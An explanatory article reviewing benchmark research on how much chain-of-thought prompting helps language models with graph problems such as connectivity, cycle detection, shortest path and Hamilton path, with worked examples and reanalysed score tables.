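# Why chain-of-thought prompting helps language models little on graph problems

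## Graphs, graph problems and step-by-step prompts

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chain-of-thought prompting (CoT) gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), where they put a few worked examples in front of the question. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B solved 56.9% of the school arithmetic word problems in GSM8K, compared with 17.9% when the examples showed only questions and answers.

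Later work found that CoT helps mainly with a few kinds of task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. On average, CoT raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics, 6.9 on logic and less than one point on everything else. The symbolic category includes finding shortest paths in a graph, so graph problems should be among the best cases for CoT. In practice, its effect on them has been small, uneven and sometimes negative.

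### Graphs and the problems people pose on them

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as cities joined by roads or people joined by friendships. *Large Language Models on Graphs* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a graph as a pair $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{E})$ of a node set and an edge set. The neighbours of a node $v$ are the nodes one edge away from it, $N(v) = \{u \in \mathcal{V} \mid (v,u) \in \mathcal{E}\}$. Edges in an undirected graph can be followed in both directions. In a directed graph each edge has one direction, so A→B allows a move from A to B but not necessarily back. A weighted graph attaches a number to each edge, such as a distance or a cost.

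One small directed graph is enough to show most of the other terms. It has seven nodes and six edges, here in shuffled order:

E→F, A→B, F→G, C→D, A→E, B→C

The question is how to get from A to G.

A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next. The only path from A to G is A→E→F→G. The connectivity problem is to decide whether any path exists between two nodes. In a directed graph the order of the two nodes matters, and here there is a path from A to G but none from G to A. A cycle is a path that comes back to its starting node. This graph has none, though an extra edge G→A would create one.

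The shortest path between two nodes is the one with the fewest edges or, in a weighted graph, the smallest total weight. In a weighted graph, the path with the fewest edges may not be the shortest. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduces NLGraph, a benchmark built from randomly generated graphs. One of its problems has two routes from node 3 to node 1. The route 3, 2, 1 has two edges of weight 3 each, for a total of 6, while the route 3, 2, 0, 1 has three edges but a total weight of only 5.

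A Hamilton path visits every node exactly once. The seven-node graph has none, because a path that goes from A to B can't reach E afterwards. Without the edge directions, D, C, B, A, E, F, G is a Hamilton path.

Connectivity, cycle detection and shortest path can be solved exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. For connectivity, doubling the graph roughly doubles the work. Finding a Hamilton path is NP-complete. A proposed path is easy to check, but the running time of every known exact method for finding one grows exponentially in the worst case. Trying every ordering of just 20 nodes would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts, though cleverer methods need fewer steps. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which The News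 International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as unsolved in late November.

The distinction is about how the work grows with the size of the graph, and it implies very little about any one small graph. Ten nodes have about 3.6 million orderings, which a laptop can check in seconds.

### Breadth-first search by hand

Breadth-first search is the standard way to answer the A-to-G question. It explores the graph in rounds, first the nodes one edge away from the start, then those two edges away, and so on. It keeps a queue of nodes to explore and a set of nodes already visited. In each round it removes every node from the queue, looks up the edges leaving those nodes, and adds each unvisited neighbour to both the queue and the visited set.

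| Round | Taken from the queue | Queue afterwards | Visited set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A | A |
| 1 | A | B, E | A, B, E |
| 2 | B, E | C, F | A, B, E, C, F |
| 3 | C, F | D, G | A, B, E, C, F, D, G |

G turns up in round 3, so the shortest path has three edges. To recover the path itself, the search also has to record where it found each node: G from F, F from E, E from A. Reading that record backwards gives A→E→F→G. (Weighted graphs need a variant, Dijkstra's algorithm, which always explores the node with the smallest total distance next.)

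The search's state is everything it has to store between rounds. In this graph, the visited set isn't needed because no node can be reached in two ways. But if we added an edge C→A and searched for a path to a node H that no edge leads to, the search would loop through A, B and C forever without the visited set.

The only real choice in the example is between B and E at the start. Each has a single outgoing edge, and nothing near A distinguishes them. Which branch contains G becomes clear only in round 3, so the problem has a lookahead of three, a measure that matters a good deal for whether models search at all. A solver that picks a branch at random and then follows the arrows is right half the time.

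Depth-first search, the main alternative, follows one branch to its end before trying another. It visits A, B, C and D, reaches a dead end, goes back to A, then visits E, F and G. Both searches require finding the right edges in a jumbled list at every step (those leaving A are second and fifth), so the encoding, the way the graph is written as text, can make the same search easier or harder.

### The same question under different prompts

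A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The conditioning on $y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$ matters most for a graph search because it makes whatever the model has already written, such as a queue, input for the next token. The model must work out anything it has not written down within the computation for a single token, which is also limited.

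For a direct answer, the prompt contains the six edges, the question and an instruction to give only the path. The model writes A, and its next token must be B or E. It has not written out any round of a search by then, so it must make the only real decision in the problem in a single token.

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. An example might consist of the edges P→Q, R→S, Q→T and P→R, a request for a path from P to S, and the answer P, R, S. This shows the model the answer format and the kind of task, but it doesn't move the choice between B and E to a later token.

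CoT prompting keeps the examples and adds the intermediate steps. The same example would now read: "P leads to Q and R; Q leads to T, and T leads nowhere; R leads to S; so the path is P, R, S." A model that imitates this on the seven-node graph writes that A leads to B and E, follows B through C to the dead end at D, and follows E through F to G before giving an answer.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the content of the steps. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed about level with plain few-shot prompting when models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and also when they wrote the steps after the answer. So extra tokens alone did not help, and the steps had to come before the answer to affect it.

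A chain of thought on a graph problem can still go wrong in two ways. First, the prompt's examples may demonstrate a bad procedure. In the samples that Wang and colleagues print from NLGraph, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer shortest-path questions by setting out to list every path with its total weight and then picking the smallest. That works on a sparse five-node graph, but a ten-node graph with every possible edge has 109,601 paths between any two nodes. Second, the model may write a false step. Asked whether a path joined nodes 4 and 5 in one small graph, GPT-3.5 wrote the route 4, 0, 6, 2, 5, although node 0 had no edge to node 6. GPT-4 answered correctly, noting that nodes 4 and 0 connect only to each other.

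Zero-shot CoT drops the examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". They prompted the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then, with that reasoning included, to complete a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% with a bare question, 33.8% with eight examples without steps, 78.7% with zero-shot CoT and 93.0% with eight worked examples. On the seven-node graph, "Let's think step by step" would prompt some written exploration, but the model could search breadth-first, search depth-first, or make a few guesses with commentary.

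Self-consistency is a vote over several chains. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the chains differed, and kept the most common final answer. PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. If three of five chains on the A-to-G question give the path A, E, F, G, while one stops at D and another jumps straight from E to G, the vote returns the correct path.

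The method assumes that correct answers agree with each other, and it was proposed only for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Graph tasks often break that assumption. For example, a topological sort orders the nodes so that every edge points forward, and the seven-node graph has 20 valid orderings. Five chains could each produce a different correct ordering, leaving the vote without a majority.

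All of these methods change only the text the model reads or how its outputs are combined. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. A reasoning model has different weights because its developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, to write a long chain before answering, whatever the prompt. On the seven-node graph, such a model might try B, hit the dead end at D, go back to A, try E, and then check each edge of its path against the list, without being told to.

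Sprague and colleagues point out that by 2024, before reasoning models became common, ordinary chat systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems. Leaving "think step by step" out of the prompt does not make such models answer directly, so a comparison that relies on it may be comparing one chain of thought with another. Sprague and colleagues told their models to answer immediately and then checked that the answer came early in the output. They also found that CoT performed about equally well with and without worked examples, unlike in the 2022 results on MultiArith.

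### Two meanings of "planning"

Papers in this area use "planning" for two quite different abilities.

In one usage, planning means choosing the procedure. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides its ten tasks on this basis. Four polynomial-time tasks, such as shortest distance, test what the paper calls direct algorithmic reasoning, which means accurately executing an established procedure. Six NP-complete tasks test "meta algorithmic planning", in which the model has to analyse the problem and pick a suitable algorithm. These include the maximum clique (the largest group of nodes in which every pair shares an edge) and the travelling salesman problem (the shortest round trip through every node). But GraphArena's prompts define the task and show one solved example, so a model facing a shortest-distance question also has to choose an algorithm, such as breadth-first search,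 though the choice is much more obvious.

Elsewhere, "planning" means finding a sequence of moves that reaches a goal. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a robot must bring a user something that isn't a fruit, and its plan is to find an energy bar, pick it up, find the user and put the bar down. This is path-finding, with situations as nodes and actions as edges, so "search" is a better word for it. On the seven-node graph, deciding to use breadth-first search is planning an algorithm, running the rounds in the table without error is following one, and the route A→E→F→G is the result of the search. A model could fail at any one of these while managing the others.

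Sprague and colleagues use "planning" to mean something closer to choosing a procedure. Their planning stage turns a question into a formal specification, such as a short Python program, and their execution stage solves it. They found that CoT helped mainly with execution, and that giving the specification to an external solver usually worked better still. If this also holds for graph problems, CoT should help most when the algorithm is obvious but requires keeping track of many intermediate results.

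### Why graph problems became tests of reasoning

A short program can mark the answers. For the A-to-G question, it only has to confirm that the path starts at A, ends at G and uses edges from the list, and it can accept any valid answer where several exist. Tang and colleagues required models to output the path or set of nodes. In one of their examples, the largest clique in a co-authorship graph had four members. DeepSeek-V2 found it, and GPT-4o found a valid clique of three. Llama3-8b named four authors who did not form a clique, so a grader that checked only the number would have marked its answer correct. Confirming that an answer is the best possible is harder for the NP-complete tasks, but those graphs have at most 30 nodes, so exact algorithms could still compute the optimum.

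Yes-or-no tasks such as connectivity give weaker evidence because random guessing scores 50% on average, and a model that relies on surface cues in the text may score higher without doing any search.

Researchers can also generate as many new graph problems as they like. Wang and colleagues argue that randomly generated graphs are very unlikely to appear word for word in a model's training data, whereas school mathematics problems may well be there. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers to random graph problems, but it may have memorised methods such as breadth-first search, which is standard in algorithms textbooks.

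Finally, a graph problem can be made harder by adding nodes, without changing the procedure that solves it. NLGraph's connectivity problems have 5 to 10 nodes in the easy set, 11 to 25 in the medium set and 26 to 35 in the hard set, so any drop in accuracy between sets comes from scale. Node counts are a poor guide to difficulty across different tasks, however. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports results on GraphArena's large graphs for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the end of 2024. It found the shortest distance 94.2% of the time in graphs of 20 to 50 nodes, but solved the travelling salesman problem only 2.0% of the time in graphs of 10 to 20 nodes.

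## How much chain-of-thought prompting gains on graph tasks

The size of CoT's gain on a graph task depends on the baseline, and researchers use two. One is the zero-shot direct answer to the bare question, and the other is few-shot prompting. CoT adds both examples and steps to the bare question, so its total gain has two parts:

$$A_{\text{CoT}} - A_{\text{zero-shot}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{few-shot}} - A_{\text{zero-shot}})}_{\text{from the examples}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{CoT}} - A_{\text{few-shot}})}_{\text{from the steps}}$$

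Here $A$ is accuracy. Examples can raise accuracy in ways that have little to do with reasoning, for instance by showing that the answer to a yes-or-no question is sometimes no. The second part is therefore the better measure of what written steps add. For zero-shot CoT, the natural baseline is the question alone.

### One set of scores, two verdicts

Wang and colleagues generated the random graphs in NLGraph by setting the number of nodes and the probability of an edge between any two of them. The standard version has 5,902 problems and the extended version has 29,370. They ran their experiments only on the standard version, to save money.

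Five of the eight tasks are connectivity, cycle detection, shortest path, topological sort and Hamilton path. In maximum flow, the goal is to send as much as possible from one node to another when every edge has a limited capacity. In bipartite matching, the goal is to form as many pairs as possible between two groups, say applicants and jobs, with no applicant or job in more than one pair. The eighth task is to simulate a graph neural network, which passes numbers between neighbouring nodes. Each node starts with two numbers, and in every round it replaces each one with the sum of its neighbours' corresponding numbers. A node whose neighbours hold (1, 2) and (3, 0) ends the round with (4, 2).

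The main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from late 2022. Prompts with examples contained four for connectivity and cycle detection, five for most other tasks, and only one for the neural-network task, because longer prompts did not fit. These are the average scores on the four tasks for which Wang and colleagues print them in full:

| NLGraph task | Zero-shot direct | Few-shot | Zero-shot CoT | CoT |
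|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 71.3 | 84.7 | 71.3 | 84.6 |
| Cycle detection | 50.0 | 70.3 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| Shortest path | 30.8 | 35.5 | 32.0 | 51.5 |
| Simulating a graph neural network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 |

The averages weight each difficulty level equally. A few don't quite match the underlying scores. The largest mismatch is in zero-shot connectivity, where the three levels average 73.3 rather than the reported 71.3. The shortest-path figures also combine two scoring methods, one that counts only optimal paths and one that gives partial credit of $1/k$ for the $k$-th shortest path.

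CoT scores 11 to 31 points higher than the question alone on all four tasks. Compared with few-shot prompting, it scores 0.2 points lower on connectivity and 3.6 lower on cycle detection, but 16.0 higher on shortest path and 31.0 higher on the neural-network task. On cycle detection, CoT beats few-shot prompting only for the smallest graphs, though Wang and colleagues list the task among the simple ones that CoT improved.

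The zero-shot score for cycle detection explains most of the disagreement. Text-davinci-003 scored exactly 50% at all three difficulty levels. Half of the graphs contain a cycle, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, and text-davinci-003 very probably did this. Adding examples to the prompt raised the score by 20 points, and adding reasoning steps then reduced the gain.

### Sampling error and graph size

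Averages also hide which differences could be luck. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ problems correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

NLGraph has 200 hard shortest-path problems, with 11 to 20 nodes each. CoT prompting led to the optimal path in 59 of them (29.5%) and few-shot prompting in 52 (26.0%). The standard error is about 3 points for each score and about 4.5 for the difference between them, so the 3.5-point gap is not evidence of a gain. A paired test could detect smaller differences, since both prompts ran on the same problems, but it needs the results for each problem. Partial-credit scores were also nearly equal, at 35.8 with CoT and 35.7 with few-shot prompting.

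On the 180 easy shortest-path problems, which have 5 to 10 nodes, accuracy was 63.9% with CoT and 31.1% with few-shot prompting, a gap of more than six standard errors. Nearly all of the 16-point average gain on shortest path therefore comes from these small graphs.

On cycle detection, CoT's gain over few-shot prompting falls at a similar rate as the graphs get harder, but from a lower start. CoT led by 4.7 points on 150 easy graphs, which is about one standard error. It trailed by 6.7 points on 600 medium graphs and by 7.8 on 400 hard ones. Both deficits are more than twice their standard errors, so the loss is probably real. On connectivity, the two prompts scored within two points of each other at every size. On the easy set, CoT got 332 of 352 problems right and few-shot prompting got 330.

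CoT clearly succeeded only on the neural-network task, where no other kind of prompt produced a fully correct answer. It also raised the share of nodes with correct numbers from 20.0% to 64.6%, although the prompt had room for only one worked example. Voting over five sampled chains moved each of the four averages up or down by at most three points.

### Tasks where the steps cost accuracy

On the other four NLGraph tasks, prompts with reasoning steps generally did no better than prompts without them, and often did worse. For topological sort and maximum flow, few-shot prompting mostly scored higher than CoT, CoT with voting, and least-to-most prompting, which has the model break a problem into easier subproblems and solve those in order.

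On Hamilton path, the bare question scored higher than every other prompt. With CoT, the model found a valid path in 40.0% of graphs with 5 to 10 nodes and 8.0% of graphs with 11 to 20, although Wang and colleagues ensured that every graph contained one. Few-shot prompting with plain examples scored 1.0 to 10.5 points below the bare question on Hamilton path and bipartite matching, though the lower end of that range is well within sampling error.

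Wang and colleagues tested whether adding more examples to the prompt would help on Hamilton path. Accuracy did not trend upwards, and it stayed below the zero-shot score on both the easy and the hard set. They suggest that examples distract the model when a problem takes hundreds of steps, and that the model fails to learn from examples how to write correct steps for such tasks. Both are guesses about the cause, because the scores would look much the same if the model had learned the procedure and then lost its place while carrying it out.

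Wang and colleagues recovered some of the losses by adding the sentence "Let's construct a graph with the nodes and edges first" to the CoT prompt. The average rose from 66.8 to 72.4 on cycle detection, slightly above few-shot prompting, and from 51.5 to 55.8 on shortest path. Part of CoT's deficit on cycle detection therefore came from the wording of the prompt. CoT still failed on Hamilton path with the new wording, where the average went from 24.0 to 22.3, which is no change given the sample.

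### "Let's think step by step" without examples

Zero-shot CoT had the worst record of any method in this period. In *Talk Like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) tested it with Google's PaLM 62B on simpler questions than NLGraph's. They used a benchmark called GraphQA, whose questions cover whether an edge exists, a node's degree (its number of neighbours), the number of nodes or edges in the graph, which nodes a given node connects to, and whether the graph contains a cycle. They wrote each graph out in nine ways and averaged the results.

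| GraphQA task | Zero-shot direct | Few-shot | Zero-shot CoT | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge existence | 44.5 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 42.8 |
| Node degree | 14.0 | 17.4 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Node count | 21.7 | 25.3 | 14.6 | 27.6 |
| Edge count | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Connected nodes | 14.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| Cycle check | 76.0 | 37.4 | 32.3 | 58.0 |

Zero-shot CoT has the lowest score in every row. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the tasks, arguing that most need no chain of deductions, so the bare question is enough. That is reasonable for counting nodes, though a score of 21.7% suggests that the model needed more than the bare question. The explanation fits cycle check badly, because finding a cycle requires following edges from node to node, and zero-shot CoT lowered the score most on that task.

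The cycle scores probably reflect the model's default answer more than its reasoning. In GraphQA, 82% of the random graphs contain a cycle, so always answering yes would beat every entry in that row. A model that ignored the graph and said yes to about 91% of questions at random would score 76.0%, the zero-shot result. If it said yes to only about 22%, it would score 32.3%, the zero-shot CoT result. Asking for steps may have just made PaLM say yes less often.

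The share of graphs that contain cycles explains why NLGraph and GraphQA show opposite effects of CoT on cycle detection. In NLGraph, CoT scores 17 points above the bare question and 4 points below few-shot prompting. In GraphQA, it scores 18 points below the bare question and 21 points above few-shot prompting. Half of NLGraph's graphs contain cycles, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. In GraphQA 82% do, so a model can score 82% by always answering "yes". The results from both benchmarks are therefore little evidence of whether writing out steps helps a model find cycles.

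GraphQA's clearest gain from CoT was on node degree, where the average score across nine ways of writing the graph rose from 14.0% to 29.2%. CoT lets the model list a node's neighbours before counting them. But the gain depended heavily on how the graph was written. Two of the nine ways accounted for 80% of it, with scores rising from 12.4% to 71.2% for one and from 25.0% to 75.0% for the other. Scores for the remaining seven rose by about four points on average.

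The zero-shot CoT scores may also be unreliable. On NLGraph's easy shortest-path problems, zero-shot CoT cut the share of exactly correct answers from 29.4% to 8.9% but raised partial credit from 46.0 to 62.4. These scores are inconsistent with the definitions that Wang and colleagues give. A path that isn't the shortest earns at most half a mark, so partial credit could be at most 54.4 with 8.9% exact answers. The exact marking probably also required the path's total weight, which the question asks for, or missed answers written in an unexpected form. On the hard problems, partial credit was higher with zero-shot CoT (44.0) than with worked examples (35.8). So text-davinci-003 may have found better routes when prompted to think step by step, but lost marks because of how it wrote its answers.

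### Models from 2024

The next generation of models needed less help from prompts. Tang and colleagues built GraphArena from real networks: co-authorships, friendships, links between knowledge-base entries, flight routes and molecules. For most of these, they took random walks through the full network, which can have millions of nodes, and kept the nodes visited most often. Each of the ten tasks has 500 small and 500 large graphs, and some problems run to 6,000 tokens. A script sorts the answers into four groups: correct, suboptimal (valid but not the best), hallucinatory (in the right format but invalid) and missing. "Feasibility" is the share of answers that are correct or suboptimal.

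Tang and colleagues tested CoT on two of the tasks. In Component, the model must find one node from each connected component, a group of nodes that can reach one another and no others. In Diameter, it must find the two nodes furthest apart and a shortest path between them. The researchers wrote worked examples by hand and gave DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4o, Llama3-8b and Mixtral prompts containing zero to four of them.

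Chain-of-thought prompting generally raised accuracy. DeepSeek-V2 improved a great deal on the Component task after a single worked example. GPT-4o and Mixtral barely changed, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number of examples grew, as it had for text-davinci-003. Tang and colleagues conclude that CoT reduces errors but does not eliminate hallucinated answers. For GPT-4o on the Diameter task, the rate of hallucinated answers rose from 16% on 5-node graphs to over 80% on 30-node graphs.

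This experiment has a weak baseline for measuring CoT, though. Tang and colleagues did not limit output length, and chat models of that year wrote out steps by default, so GPT-4o probably did not answer directly even when given no worked examples. The experiment measures whether the steps in the worked examples improve on the model's own, and for GPT-4o they mostly didn't.

*GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of prompts. It combines seven kinds of random graph, seven text formats and nine kinds of prompt on six tasks, giving 241,726 questions on graphs of 5 to 30 nodes. The tasks are connectivity, cycle detection, shortest path, diameter, triangle counting and BFS order, which means listing the nodes in the order breadth-first search visits them. The first version of the benchmark covered five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1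 8B and Phi-4, and four closed models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

The table below gives the changes in accuracy, in points, averaged over easy, medium and hard graphs.

| GraphOmni task | CoT minus few-shot, open | CoT minus few-shot, closed | Zero-shot CoT minus zero-shot, open | Zero-shot CoT minus zero-shot, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS order | +3.9 | +5.9 | −4.7 | +1.5 |
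| Connectivity | +1.4 | +4.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| Cycle detection | −0.1 | +2.3 | +0.5 | −2.4 |
| Diameter | −3.5 | −0.7 | −3.4 | +1.7 |
| Shortest path | +4.0 | +1.7 | −19.2 | +2.4 |
| Triangle counting | −2.1 | +0.7 | −0.5 | +1.3 |

Worked steps have small effects, all under six points, but the direction on each task is fairly consistent. CoT beat few-shot prompting on BFS order and shortest path for both groups of models at all three sizes, and it trailed few-shot prompting on diameter in all six comparisons. The 95% margins that Xu and colleagues report are several points wide, but they describe the spread across models, formats and graph types, and both prompts were tested on the same combinations of these. The consistent direction is therefore better evidence about the effect than the margins are.

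Chain-of-thought prompting may work badly on diameter because the written solution is so long. The model has to find the shortest path between every pair of nodes and keep the longest of those, and a graph of 30 nodes has 435 pairs. Solved examples without steps raised the open models' accuracy on easy graphs from 25.9% to 51.4%. Adding steps to the examples lowered it to 45.9%.

The closed models showed a different pattern from the open ones. On easy BFS-order problems they scored 78.9% with the bare question, 73.2% with plain examples and 80.0% with worked examples. The plain examples lowered the score, and adding steps restored it. These models probably already wrote out steps when given the bare question, while the plain examples prompted them to skip straight to the answer. Much of their gain from CoT over few-shot prompting therefore recovers what they lost with few-shot prompting.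 Compared with the bare question, CoT changed their BFS-order scores by an average of −0.1 points.

The 19-point loss on shortest path for open models is ambiguous in the same way as NLGraph's zero-shot CoT result. GraphOmni's marking script searches for set phrases such as "The shortest path from node X to node Y is". A small model that reasons at length, and has seen no example of the expected ending, may never write the phrase. Wrong routes could equally explain the loss.

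Xu and colleagues later extended the benchmark to more models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Examples still helped the open models but made little difference to the closed ones. For the closed models, zero-shot CoT ranked above few-shot prompting. No single kind of prompt was best across tasks. On the diameter task, GPT-4o's scores could vary by as much as 40 points depending on the combination of prompt and text format.

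### Against the average for symbolic tasks

These results need to be reconciled with the 14.2-point average gain on symbolic tasks that Sprague and colleagues found. Their procedure affects the comparison. They started from 4,642 papers at three conferences in 2024, kept the 516 that mentioned CoT at least twice, and searched those for comparisons between CoT and direct answers on the same model and dataset, which left 110 papers. When a paper tried several prompts, they took the best CoT prompt and the best direct one, with or without examples. They excluded methods that run the model more than once, such as voting, and models with outside tools.

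The same rule, applied to the graph benchmarks, gives much lower numbers. The calculation takes the better of CoT and zero-shot CoT and subtracts the better of the zero-shot and few-shot scores:

| Benchmark and models | Tasks in the average | Best CoT minus best direct |
|---|---|---|
| NLGraph, text-davinci-003 | 4 with printed averages | +10.8 |
| GraphQA, PaLM 62B | 6 | −1.1 |
| GraphOmni, open models | 6 | +0.6 |
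| GraphOmni, closed models | 6 | +1.4 |

Even NLGraph's average overstates the gain from CoT because it excludes the four tasks on which CoT had no effect or reduced performance. Counting those tasks as zero lowers the average over all eight to 5.4 points, and the true average is lower because their combined effect was negative.

Some of this gap arises because researchers who write about CoT tend to test it where they expect it to work. The symbolic category includes coin-flip tracking and word sorting, which consist of many small, identical operations. Gains also vary within the category, so a large average gain on symbolic tasks is compatible with no gain on a particular graph task. NLGraph's four printed tasks gained nearly 11 points on average, but two of them gained nothing and one gained 31.

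The tasks that fit the general pattern resemble coin flips and word sorting. To simulate a graph neural network, the model adds a few numbers for one node, writes the result and moves on to the next. To find a node's degree, it lists the neighbours and counts them. Finding a short path in a ten-node graph, or listing the nodes in breadth-first order, takes a few rounds of looking up neighbours. Each step is easy, and the model can read earlier results from its own text. This agrees with Sprague and colleagues' finding about execution.

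Connectivity is an exception because there was little left to gain. Few-shot prompting already scored 85% on NLGraph, and the closed models in GraphOmni reached 93% when given only the question. Some of those direct answers may not involve any search, since NLGraph's scores fell sharply on connectivity problems designed so that surface cues would not work. Hamilton path is an exception one might expect, because no simple procedure exists for the steps to follow.

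CoT also scored below few-shot prompting on topological sort, which is harder to explain. A short textbook method solves the problem by repeatedly removing a node that no remaining edge points to, and it requires the kind of bookkeeping that written steps should make easier. Maximum flow also has well-known exact algorithms, though they are longer. If written steps help with execution, it is also odd that their benefit on shortest path nearly vanished when the graphs grew from ten nodes to twenty, since the procedure is the same and only the amount of execution increases.

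The table below sorts the results by task. The baseline is few-shot prompting unless the cell lists another. The middle column contains changes that are less than three points or within sampling error. "Open" and "closed" refer to GraphOmni's two groups of models.

| Task | CoT helped | No clear change | CoT hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a graph neural network | NLGraph: 0.0 to 31.0 | | |
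| Node degree | GraphQA: 17.4 to 29.2 | | |
| BFS order | GraphOmni: open +3.9, closed +5.9 | | |
| Shortest path | NLGraph, up to 10 nodes: 31.1 to 63.9; GraphOmni: open +4.0 | NLGraph, 11 to 20 nodes: 26.0 to 29.5; GraphOmni: closed +1.7 | |
| Connected component | GraphArena: DeepSeek-V2, against no worked examples | GraphArena: GPT-4o and Mixtral, against no worked examples | |
| Connectivity | GraphOmni: closed +4.9 | NLGraph: 84.7 to 84.6; GraphOmni: open +1.4 | |
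| Edge existence | GraphQA: 36.8 to 42.8 | GraphQA, against zero-shot: 44.5 to 42.8 | |
| Cycle detection | GraphQA: 37.4 to 58.0 | GraphOmni: open −0.1, closed +2.3 | NLGraph: 70.3 to 66.8; GraphQA, against zero-shot: 76.0 to 58.0 |
| Node count, edge count, connected nodes | | GraphQA: +0.7 to +2.3 | |
| Bipartite matching | | NLGraph: marginal | |
| Triangle counting | | GraphOmni: open −2.1, closed +0.7 | |
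| Diameter | | GraphOmni: closed −0.7; GraphArena: GPT-4o and Mixtral, against no worked examples | GraphOmni: open −3.5 |
| Topological sort, maximum flow | | | NLGraph: mostly below few-shot |
| Hamilton path | | | NLGraph: below zero-shot at both sizes |

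## Correct answers without search

On NLGraph's connectivity problems, text-davinci-003 reached about 85% accuracy with few-shot prompting, and adding worked steps did not improve it, possibly because the model answered many of the questions without looking for a path. In a random graph, a node with many edges appears often in the edge list and probably has a path to most other nodes, so how often a node appears can help predict the answer without search. Such a cue is called a shortcut. If the model already uses a shortcut when it answers directly, written steps can improve accuracy only on problems where the shortcut fails. Written steps can also change the score for reasons unrelated to search, such as by making the model more likely to answer "no".

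### Chains and cliques

Wang and colleagues built two sets of 120 connectivity problems on which counting node mentions gives the wrong answer. In the chain set, each graph consists of separate chains, and the two queried nodes are the ends of one chain. They are connected, but each has a single edge and so appears only once in the edge list. In the clique set, each graph consists of separate dense groups, and the two queried nodes come from different groups. They appear often in the edge list but are not connected.

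The correct answer is "yes" for every chain question and "no" for every clique question. Accuracy on chains is therefore the percentage of "yes" answers, and accuracy on cliques is 100 minus that percentage, assuming the model always answers one or the other. The last two columns below are calculated this way.

| Prompt | Accuracy, ordinary problems | Accuracy, chains | Accuracy, cliques | "Yes" on cliques | "Yes" on chains minus "yes" on cliques |
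|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 39.2 | 12.5 |
| Few-shot | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 18.3 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 45.0 |
| CoT | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 25.8 |
| CoT with voting | 82.7 | 44.2 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 27.5 |

CoT accuracy fell by 44.5 points on chains, about ten times the standard error for 120 problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on spurious correlations, and suggest, for example, that they count how often a node is mentioned.

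The clique scores fit that suggestion badly. A model that counted mentions would say "yes" more often on cliques than on chains, which would make the last column negative, but it is positive for every prompt. With CoT, the model scored as well on cliques as on ordinary problems, although the cliques should have misled it if it were counting mentions.

A bias towards one answer explains part of the pattern. CoT led the model to say "no" to most questions in both sets, which lowered its score on chains and raised it on cliques. Zero-shot CoT pushed the model towards "yes". Its score rose from 66.0% to 92.5% on chains, but the model also claimed a path in nearly half of the clique problems, where none exists. Averaged over both sets, zero-shot CoT scored 72.5% and CoT 62.9%, the reverse of their order on ordinary problems.

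Bias can't fully explain the results either, because a model that ignored the graph would have a zero in the last column. That column isn't clean evidence of search, though, since chain graphs have far fewer edges and a model could tell the two sets apart by the length of the list. A third possibility is that the model searched but made a mistake. If it followed a chain for a few edges, missed the next one and answered "no", it would score badly on chains and well on cliques. Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish this failure from a bias towards "no".

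The best evidence that networks can learn to rely on node degree comes from much smaller versions of the networks behind language models. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. Given a table of which nodes share an edge, the network had to predict whether a path joined each pair of nodes. It was correct on every pair in nearly all new random graphs, but in almost none of the graphs made of two ten-node chains or two ten-node cliques.

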